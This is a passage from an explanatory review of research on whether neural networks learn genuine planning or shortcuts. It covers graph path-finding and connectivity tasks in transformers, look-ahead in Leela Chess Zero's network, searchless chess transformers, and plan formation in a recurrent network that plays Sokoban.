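Later experiments found that the cheat explained only part of the failure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict the next two nodes at each point instead of one. With 500,000 examples of a two-arm graph, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They then built a tree that branches at every step, so that a network can't produce the answer just by following links. Standard training began to succeed on this tree as the data or the network grew, but predicting extra nodes still worked better in most settings. Their analysis of a two-layer transformer suggests that the extra prediction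 gives the first layer its own signal to attend to the goal, after which the second layer can learn to find the node that links to it.

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token prediction but counted the network's errors on the description of the graph as well as on the path. With up to 50 million examples, standard transformers learned the task almost perfectly for most graph shapes. When only errors on the path counted, the transformers failed. Trainin and colleagues leave open why predicting a list of random links helps so much.

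Changing the order in which a network writes its answer also helps. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy on graphs with five arms. Diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, came close to perfect accuracy, though some runs stalled. Trainin and colleagues found that their diffusion model filled in the path backwards from the goal, one link at a time. They conclude that it found an efficient shortcut and did not really learn to look ahead.

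*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between representing a solution and finding it. Xu and colleagues trained each network on arms of a single length and asked only for the first node, so it had no easier examples to build on. A small transformer trained from scratch learned arms with three nodes after the start but not four, and making it deeper didn't help. This is consistent with the original failure, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four nodes after the start. With further training, the much larger language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned arms with up to five. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it handled seven with a few worked examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

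Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet some models trained on shorter problems beat chance at those lengths. Weights that can trace six links therefore exist, and gradient descent can find them when training on shorter problems, but it did not find them when training on six-step problems alone. When the training examples spelled out the backward trace, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 weight updates.

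The exact limit probably depends on the training method. Trainin and colleagues got small transformers past three steps by including the graph in the loss. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have helped the large commercial models.

### Learning to search from the right data

Saparov and colleagues had much more success using more varied graphs. Their networks received a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to output the next node on a path to the goal. They measured each problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a search must go from the start before it can identify the correct next node.

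In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs scored 99% on new graphs of the same kind but only 26% on problems with a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and known rules of thumb did not help. After 883 million examples, a network with the same architecture scored at least 96% at every lookahead.

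To find out how the network did this, they changed individual attention weights and parts of the input and traced which changes affected the answer. The network appeared to use what they call path merging. Each node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer combines these sets. In the path-star example, suppose every node begins by storing the node it links to. After one round of merging, 62's set includes 9, and 50's set includes 23. After another, 62's set also includes 23, so the network can identify 62 as the right next step from 7. The distance the sets cover can double at every layer, so a few layers can cover a long path.

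This is a real search, carried out from every node at once. Saparov and colleagues found path merging in 92% to 99% of the test problems they analysed at each lookahead, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. They don't rule out that the network also used other methods on some problems. The network didn't always merge the largest sets available, which may be why one trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but got steadily worse after that.

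Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs approached 50 nodes. They also compared networks with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million weights on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much more training they needed to reach a solution. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled on larger graphs. These networks are small by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

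Xu and colleagues and Frydenlund both point to the mixture of easy and hard problems to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to search when the path-star networks failed. A network can learn to look one step ahead from the easy problems, then reuse that operation on the harder ones. Another difference is that every token in the main experiments of Saparov and colleagues could receive information from every other token, while information in the path-star transformers could flow only forwards. Frydenlund found that the standard path-star task became learnable when the links of each arm appeared in order, so the one-way flow accounts for some of the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues also tried decoder-only networks and saw the same trouble with larger graphs.

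### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues offer a more general theory of which tasks are hard to learn. A transformer trained to say whether two points in a random graph were connected soon reached more than 80% accuracy, but it seemed to rely on clues such as how many links each point had, so they designed a task without such clues.

In the cycle task, the network receives a shuffled list of links that form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. It must determine whether two marked points are connected, which they are only when there is a single ring. Every point has exactly two neighbours, so counting links doesn't help. Any n − 1 links also look the same in both cases, because closing even a ring of n points takes n links. A network that considers fewer than n links at a time therefore gets no information about the answer.

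Abbe and colleagues call the number of tokens that a learner must consider together the globality degree. Formally, let X be an input of n tokens, Y the correct answer, and P̂ the count of how often each token occurs in X. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

for some constant c. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the tokens at those positions, together with the overall counts, reveal about the answer. The threshold is low, since it requires only a slight clue that doesn't fade too quickly as the inputs grow. For the cycle task, the globality degree is at least n. For the parity of k bits, with k no more than half the input, it is k, because any k − 1 of the bits reveal nothing.

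They conjecture that a standard transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. They reason that gradient descent needs partial success to build on. If no small group of tokens provides information about the answer, small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

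Their experiments fit this. The training needed for the cycle task rose roughly exponentially with n, and a transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn it within 100,000 updates once n reached 7, a graph of only 14 points. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size can represent the solution. When the training examples included a written walk around the ring, the globality degree fell to 3, since each step depended on only a few tokens, and the network learned the task easily. A second conjecture, which they also prove in a special case, is that extra room for writing would not be enough without examples of what to write.

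The theory accounts well for the path-star results. If a network uses fewer links than one arm contains, it can identify the neighbours of the start but cannot determine which of them leads to the goal, which is where the failed networks stopped. The theory also suggests why mixed training data help. When some paths are short, the network can get those examples right with only a few links, which gives it a starting point for learning the longer ones.

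The barrier is still mostly a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues' proof that training fails covers only a variant of the cycle task with one ring or three, and only an idealised form of gradient descent on transformers with random starting weights. A pretrained language model may already have learned some of the steps it needs. The theory also concerns how difficulty grows with input size, so it doesn't predict whether a particular network will learn to trace four links or five.

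### Failure without a rival

To show that training prefers one solution over another, an experiment needs two solutions that fit the training data equally well. Most of these experiments had only one, so their failures don't show that training is biased against search. In Frydenlund's runs with fresh examples, a network that guessed between two arms had a loss of about 0.69 on the first node, while one that traced the correct arm could have brought it close to zero. Gradient descent ended at guessing because it couldn't find the solution with the lower loss.

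The original path-star experiment is a more awkward case. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their networks on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, in most cases until they got every training example right, but the networks still chose the first step at random on new graphs. They must have memorised that step for each training graph. Tracing the path would have fitted the training examples equally well, so this looks like a preference for memorising.

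That interpretation is doubtful because Frydenlund's networks still didn't learn to trace when they were trained on fresh examples, which left nothing to memorise. If training could have produced either solution and had simply favoured memorising, removing that option should have led to tracing. Training probably couldn't produce tracing in either experiment. The two solutions also worked equally well only on the training graphs, since a memorised answer doesn't help on another graph drawn from the same source.

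The successes don't establish a preference for search either. Saparov and colleagues built their balanced data so that rules of thumb would fail, which left no known alternative to search that fit the data equally well. Testing for a preference requires a task where both search and a shortcut fit the data perfectly and training can find either one.

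## Graph connectivity: how the training data decide between an algorithm and a shortcut

Deciding which points in a graph are connected is closer to such a task, because training can produce both a search and a shortcut for it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained the same architecture on different selections of random graphs and found that the choice of graphs affected how much the network relied on each method. They explain the result with a simplified transformer whose weights split into a part that searches and a part that counts links.

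### Searching from every node at once

The network receives a graph of n nodes as an n-by-n table. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. In a single forward pass, the network has to produce a second table showing, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. Ye and colleagues count a graph as solved only if every entry in the second table is right.

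This is a simpler form of search. The network has to work out where paths lead, but it doesn't have to compare their lengths or write out a path. It has to do this for every starting node at once, with one list of numbers for each node, much as the path-merging networks did.

The algorithm consists of multiplying the table by itself. Take a chain of four nodes:

```
1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4

      1  2  3  4
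1     1  1  0  0
2     1  1  1  0
3     0  1  1  1
4     0  0  1  1
```

Call this table A. In its k-th power, Aᵏ, the entry in row i and column j is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps, if staying put counts as a step. The row for node 1 changes like this:

| Power | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

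The 1 at the end of the last row counts a single walk, 1, 2, 3, 4. The 3 beside it counts the walks to node 3 that pause once, at node 1, 2 or 3. Because walks can pause, an entry that has become positive stays positive at higher powers. An entry for two nodes in separate pieces of the graph is zero at every power. The positive entries therefore show exactly which nodes are connected once the power is at least the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes).

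An attention layer can triple the power. It compares every pair of rows and adds to each row the rows that match it. If each row covers the nodes within m steps, rows i and k overlap whenever nodes i and k are at most 2m steps apart. Adding row k to row i extends row i's reach by another m steps, for a total of 3m. In the chain, row 1 covers nodes 1 and 2, and row 3 covers nodes 2, 3 and 4. They overlap at node 2, so the layer adds row 3 to row 1, which now covers node 4 as well. In terms of the table, the layer computes Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ. One layer reaches 3 steps, two reach 9, and L layers reach 3ᴸ.

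Attention makes this fast growth possible because it can compare nodes that aren't linked. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) point out in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a network passing messages only along a graph's links needs far more layers.

Ye and colleagues prove that 3ᴸ is also the limit for their simplified transformer if it has no negative weights. If such a network ever connects two separate nodes by mistake, they can build a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 that preserves the mistake. If it never does, information spreads at most 3ᴸ steps, so the network misses any pair 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart. They call 3ᴸ the network's capacity. Trained networks matched this limit. Those with two layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, those with three layers were as accurate on pairs up to 27 steps apart, and neither was reliable beyond that.

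Earlier theory was much less exact. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that some transformer with d layers can solve connectivity on every graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. For graphs of 20 nodes, this guarantees that a solution exists only with 29 layers or more. With an exact limit, we can tell which training graphs the algorithm can solve.

### A capable network that learned a shortcut

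Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes. Each possible link was present with probability 0.08, so a node had about 1.5 links on average. Each graph appeared only once, and there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs, too many for a lookup table. The network got almost every new graph from the same source entirely right.

They then tested it on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten, where every node in a clique is linked to every other. The share of graphs it solved fell almost to zero. Two layers are enough to solve both kinds of graph, since the greatest distance between connected nodes is 9 in the chains and 1 in the cliques.

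To find out what such a network learns instead, they studied the simplified version, called a disentangled transformer. Each layer appends its results to a node's list of numbers instead of adding them to the existing numbers, which makes it easier to trace what each weight does. A layer's weights determine how strongly the nodes in each pair attend to each other.

Renaming the nodes of a graph shouldn't change which ones are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer respects this symmetry, and no weight is negative, then each n × n block of weights must have the form

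aI + bJ

where a and b are numbers, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a table of ones. The reason is that a weight relating two nodes can depend only on whether they are the same node, because anything else would treat some names differently from others.

The two terms do very different things. In the first layer, aI scores a pair of nodes by the number of entries their rows share, which is the matching step that produces powers of A. This is the algorithmic channel. The other term, bJ, multiplies the two row totals together. A row total is the node's number of links plus one for the node itself, so this term ignores where the links go. This is the heuristic channel. With a and b both set to 1, the first-layer scores for the test graphs are:

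| Pair of nodes | Algorithmic channel | Heuristic channel |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques | 0 | 100 |
| Neighbours in the middle of a chain | 2 | 9 |
| In the middles of different chains | 0 | 9 |

The heuristic works well on many random graphs, because nodes with many links tend to belong to the same large component. It can't distinguish the components when the graph consists of two cliques or two chains.

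### What strengthens and weakens the shortcut

Suppose training increases b slightly. The scores of many pairs rise, including some that aren't connected. Let Dᵢⱼ be the rise in the score of pair i, j, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the network gives to their being connected. With the loss that Ye and colleagues use, the resulting change in loss is proportional to the average over training graphs of

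(sum of Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs) − (sum of Dᵢⱼ × (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ over connected pairs)

Gradient descent lowers b if the result is positive and raises it if the result is negative. The balance shifts during training because of the factor (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for a connected pair that the network gives a probability of 0.1 but about 0.01 for one that it gives a probability of 0.99.

At the start, the network gives low probabilities to most connected pairs, so raising any score helps and both channels grow. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight nodes, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 updates. By the end of the phase, the network has learned the easy connected pairs, and their terms contribute almost nothing to the sum.

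After that, the outcome depends on the remaining pairs. Unconnected pairs push b down, because the heuristic links them by mistake. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the algorithm push b up. The algorithmic channel scores these pairs zero however large a becomes, so until the heuristic raises their probability, it stays near zero and their factor stays very large.

Disconnected graphs therefore weaken the shortcut. A connected graph never does, even if its diameter is small, because "yes" is the right answer for every pair of nodes in it.

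Ye and colleagues prove that if the downward push on b is stronger than the upward push at the point where training settles, b must be zero there and only the algorithm remains. They also prove that each connected graph beyond capacity pushes b up from zero. But in the first proof they assume that the downward push is stronger at that point, rather than deriving this from the proportion of graphs within capacity, so the claim that the right data lead to the algorithm depends partly on the experiments.

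The theorems about training also assume that the weights start in the form aI + bJ and never become negative, that gradient descent averages over all possible random graphs rather than a sample, and that the loss includes a penalty on large weights. The proof of the capacity limit applies to two layers and graphs of at least 23 nodes, so it does not cover the slightly smaller 20-node graphs in the main experiment.

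Ye and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in their experiments. They trained disentangled transformers from random weights without imposing the symmetry or forbidding negative values, and the weights still came close to the form aI + bJ. They also tested more ordinary transformers with the usual additional operations, though these used a different attention formula from most language models.

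### Changing the training graphs

According to the theory, removing the training graphs that the algorithm can't solve should fix the problem. For a one-layer network, these are graphs with a diameter above 3. Ye and colleagues measured each channel's share of the weights by its contribution to their total squared size. With unrestricted training graphs, the heuristic's share rose and then fell, but the network ended as a mixture of the heuristic and the algorithm. When the graphs that the algorithm can't solve were removed, the algorithm's share rose to nearly 100%.

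Restricting the training graphs also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer. When it was trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it learned to solve the two-chain graphs that the original network had failed on, and it did better on the two cliques.

Removing too many graphs caused a different failure. For one-layer networks, whose capacity is 3, Ye and colleagues varied the largest diameter in the training set and tested the networks on pairs of short chains:

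| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, below capacity | solved | failed |
| 3, at capacity | good accuracy | good accuracy |
| 4, beyond capacity | poor accuracy | poor accuracy |

These results varied with the density of the training graphs. With a limit of 3, the networks learned the algorithm when the probability of each link was between about 0.1 and 0.32.

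The training data shift the balance between the algorithm and the shortcut gradually. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small proportion of graphs beyond the network's capacity, it still solved every two-chain test graph as long as the algorithmic share of the weights stayed above roughly 90%. With more such graphs the share fell, and *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy on individual pairs fell in proportion to it.

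### Pressure from the data, or a preference?

The two-layer transformer that failed on the chains had the same architecture as the one that solved them. A proof that two layers can carry out the algorithm applies to both, so it gives no basis for predicting which one would use the algorithm.

The algorithm and the shortcut didn't fit the training data equally well, so the comparison doesn't show that training prefers one when both do. Consider a connected chain of 11 nodes in the training set of a two-layer network. The algorithm alone gets 54 of the 55 pairs right, but it gives the two ends, which are 10 steps apart, a probability near zero of being connected. If that probability is 0.001, the pair adds about 6.9 to the loss, ten times as much as a guess of one half would. Using the shortcut lowers the loss on this chain, so training could favour it even without a bias towards shortcuts.

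When every training graph is within the network's capacity, the algorithm can solve them all, while the link-counting shortcut makes mistakes on the disconnected ones. Those mistakes increase the training loss, so gradient descent pushes the network away from the shortcut.

A related network makes this pressure easy to calculate. Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer that applies one layer K times, again tripling its reach each time. They prove that, from suitably symmetric starting weights, training leads to an output that mixes a power of a table derived from the graph with a uniform table that treats every pair alike. The graph's part of the mixture is

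q = κ / (κ + δ)

Here κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph, minus one, and δ is the average squared error that would remain if the network used only the graph. If the graphs have two pieces on average and δ is 0.25, then q is 0.8 and the uniform table makes up the other 0.2. If δ is zero, the uniform table gets no weight. For any given training set, one value of q has a lower loss than all the others, so the choice of q does not depend on a preference between equally good solutions.

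The small uniform part can cause errors when the network runs for more repetitions than it was trained with. Yang and colleagues trained such a network with three repetitions on graphs made of 4-node chains. It correctly separated two 16-node chains when run with six repetitions, but with too many it began to treat them as connected, because each repetition gave the uniform part more influence.

The theory of Ye and colleagues does cover one kind of tie. If the pushes on the heuristic channel cancel exactly, the penalty on large weights still shrinks b to zero. This is a preference between solutions that fit the training data equally well, but it comes from a term that engineers add to the loss. A fuller test would need a shortcut that is right on every training graph. Such shortcuts exist for some graphs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) observes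 that on certain grids, comparing the positions of two nodes is enough to tell whether a path leads from one to the other.

The one-layer networks trained on graphs of diameter 2 or less are the closest case to a choice between equally good solutions. Searching two steps or three would have classified every training pair correctly, but the networks failed on chains of length 3. Training seems to have favoured the shorter search. Because both solutions are versions of the same algorithm, this result doesn't show whether training favours search over link counting.

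After their networks failed on chains and cliques, Ye and colleagues tried adding layers, but the deeper networks failed too. Pressure from the training data does not easily explain this result. A three-layer network can handle paths of up to 27 steps, and no graph of 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so the algorithm could have solved every training graph. A lack of long paths in training might explain the failure on chains, but not on cliques, where every node is one step from the rest of its group. Each node in the cliques also had nine links, instead of the one or two typical of training. Gradient descent may have favored a shortcut that fitted the training graphs about as well as the algorithm, or it may have been unable to find the algorithm in the deeper networks.

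## What it shows to find planning inside a game-playing network

Ye and colleagues knew in advance which algorithm and which shortcut their graph networks might learn. Nobody knows the equivalent candidates for chess, so to find out how a chess network picks its moves, researchers have to look for signs of planning inside a trained network.

### Looking for future moves in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, and ran it without the engine's search program. A slightly smaller network of this kind, also playing without search, has been rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

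The researchers filtered the puzzles with a smaller, weaker network of about 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if this network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less and Leela's network gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that each puzzle had one clear line of play to look for.

In one of the remaining puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who has not noticed the rook move, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

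The main test was activation patching, a way to find which parts of a network hold information that its answer depends on. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second position with one small change, such as an added pawn. The change had to spoil the winning move according to Leela's network while barely affecting the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela's network on the original position, but at one layer replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the changed position. If the network then rated the winning move lower, the original numbers for that square had held information its answer depended on.

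In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 1.88 takes a probability of 50% down to 13%. The comparison square was the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which takes 50% down to about 37%.

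They also found a route the information could take from h4 to g6. One of the 360 attention heads, L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other. For each position, it computes 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. One of these controls how much information the first move's square receives from the third move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

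Other heads connect squares that a piece could move between: 22 for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles whose winning line continued past the third move, the team blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to use these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

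Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The trained network therefore contains information about the third move, which the patching shows it uses.

Leela's network looks ahead on these puzzles, but the effect is uneven. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands elsewhere, the effects were weaker, and the crucial weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices. Erik Jenner has also said that the team's early results,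 on unfiltered puzzles, were noisy and often small.

### Further ahead, and along more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network to look for later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. A probe could sometimes find the square of the seventh move. Its accuracy was low, but better than on a network with random weights.

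The head L12H12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. Its effect depended on which moves landed on the same square, and was similar for the same pattern at different distances. This suggests one reusable mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. The mechanism was still specialised, since L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and a different head, L12H17, was more active when it did not.

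Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

A network that searched would behave like this, because finding that one line is worse should make the other more attractive. A network that scored each first move separately by recognising patterns would also behave like this, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

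### Patterns several moves long

A critic of the original study raised this objection in 2024. Suppose a network has learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. To apply this pattern, it has to check that h4 is available to the rook. Patching h4 would disrupt its answer, and a probe could decode the rook move, even though the network had never worked through the moves one by one.

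The difference between following the moves and recognising a pattern should appear when a position contains an unfamiliar defence. Suppose a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and nothing like this happened in the training games. A network that follows the moves would find the block, while one that recognises the pattern would give up its knight for nothing. Recognising the pattern arguably still counts as look-ahead in the broad sense, since the pattern includes a later move. The dispute is mainly about whether the network has a general method that works on combinations that were not in its training games.

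To test this, the critic used a second output of Leela's network, its estimate of the chances of a win, draw or loss. A network that has found a forced checkmate should also predict a win. The critic gathered 193,704 problems by chess composers, who try to make the solution hard to guess, and kept 1,895 with ordinary rules and only one winning move. About two-thirds of these were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

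The network chose the right first move in just over half of the problems. Overall, it solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones. It put White's chance of winning at about 40% on average when it solved a checkmate problem, however long the solution was, and at about 30% when it failed. If White had far fewer pieces, the estimate fell almost to zero, even in problems where the network had picked the winning move. The critic concluded that calculating moves ahead could not explain much of the network's strength, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

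Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard. The network might often pick the right first move because it looked natural, without working out why it won. The original study had removed such cases by discarding every puzzle that the weaker network could solve, so a correct answer on the remaining puzzles was better evidence that Leela's network had detected the tactic. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

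Jenner also doubted that a sharp line separates recognising patterns from looking ahead. At one extreme is a lookup table, and at the other is a search through every possible continuation with no rules of thumb. In between, a network might learn the knight sacrifice for one corner of the board, then for its mirror image, then for any pawn that cannot safely capture. Jenner placed Leela's network far from both extremes.

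The win estimates are the critic's best evidence. A program that had calculated a forced checkmate to the end would put the chance of winning near 100%, so the network probably did not calculate the whole solution in most of these problems. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead over two or three moves in puzzles from ordinary games, and the win estimates don't rule that out. The win estimate also comes from separate final layers, which may not use everything the move output uses. The result on longer checkmates is harder to interpret because, as the critic pointed out, composers may hide the first move better in short problems.

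Both sides accept that the network could be a mixture, but they differ over how much of its play each part explains. The critic thought that ruling out deliberate calculation would require either much better tools for examining networks or several training runs with control over the training data. Neither side had more than one trained network to examine.

### Strong play without a search program

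Playing strength can't settle the matter either. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the chance of winning after every legal move in 10 million human chess games. It learned from 15.3 billion estimates made by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. The transformer plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

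It also did well on a set of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right:

| Player | Runs a search program | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | no | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position evaluations only | no | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | no | 88.6% |
| Leela, position evaluations only | no | 95.9% |
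| Leela with search | yes | 99.6% |

The transformer can't have memorised the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but their only evidence is that its answers are close to Stockfish's. The training targets were cached values, like the distances stored in each room of the maze, and the transformer may instead have learned general patterns that predict those values in new positions.

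A network could use extra layers to look further ahead, so the effect of depth might have provided a clue to whether networks search. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller transformers with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. Those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. The networks may not have used their layers for search, or training may have failed to find a deeper search. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled out any benefit from depth.

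Even a failure that looks like an absence of planning can have another cause. The transformer sometimes reached an overwhelmingly winning position and then switched between several winning plans without completing any of them. But Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. A network that searched well could have learned from those labels that a faster checkmate was no better than a slower one.

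Unfamiliar starting positions are a better test of whether a network relies on memorised play. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so standard openings help little. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's preferred moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The transformer finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, although 99.36% of its Chess960 moves were legal.

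The drop disappeared on Lichess, where the transformer played humans and other programs and was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, whereas human players also depend on familiar patterns and openings. If so, the transformer lost about as much from the shuffled starting positions as its human opponents did.

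The transformer's weaker tournament results in Chess960 suggest some reliance on learned patterns. But a network that searched would also need to learn how to judge positions, and those judgments could also become less accurate in Chess960. The results therefore don't show which part of the transformer's method failed.

### Extra time to think in Sokoban

The evidence from Sokoban is stronger, because researchers have traced how a network makes its plan. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

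*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the recurrent network that later studies examined. The network's layers keep a set of numbers for every square of the grid and update them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. A larger version solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

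In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network to measure how much it gains from extra time to compute. They made it wait at the start of each level while it kept receiving the same picture of the board. Six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The levels that benefited tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time.

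The agent had even learned to gain time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these often stood still instead of circling, so the network was evidently doing something useful with the time.

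### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the numbers the network stores for each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

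As the network computed during five waiting steps before the first move, its routes became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It could also revise its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training.

To check whether these routes influence the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's internal numbers to favour the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route.

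After edits to the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own route and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of those that tested a box's route. Edits using random patterns of similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. The agent therefore acts on the routes that the probes read. These routes also became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time, as one would expect if it used that time to improve its routes.

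These levels were simple and made by hand. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy, but changing those movements was harder. Editing a box's predicted direction changed its actual movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits that would have got a box stuck often failed, and the agent usually made a better plan once the editing stopped.

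They also reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They could not find a value attached to each plan, or two competing plans present at the same time. The extra time the network needed on a level also did not correlate with how much work a standard search program had to do to solve it. If they are right, the network had a plan and improved it, but did not choose between alternatives.

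### How the network builds its plan

A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues found a much simpler description of the plan. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, 59 of which they identified as path channels. Most path channels each stand for one direction. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

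Because the plan is written so directly in these channels, they could read from the network's weights how it takes shape:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
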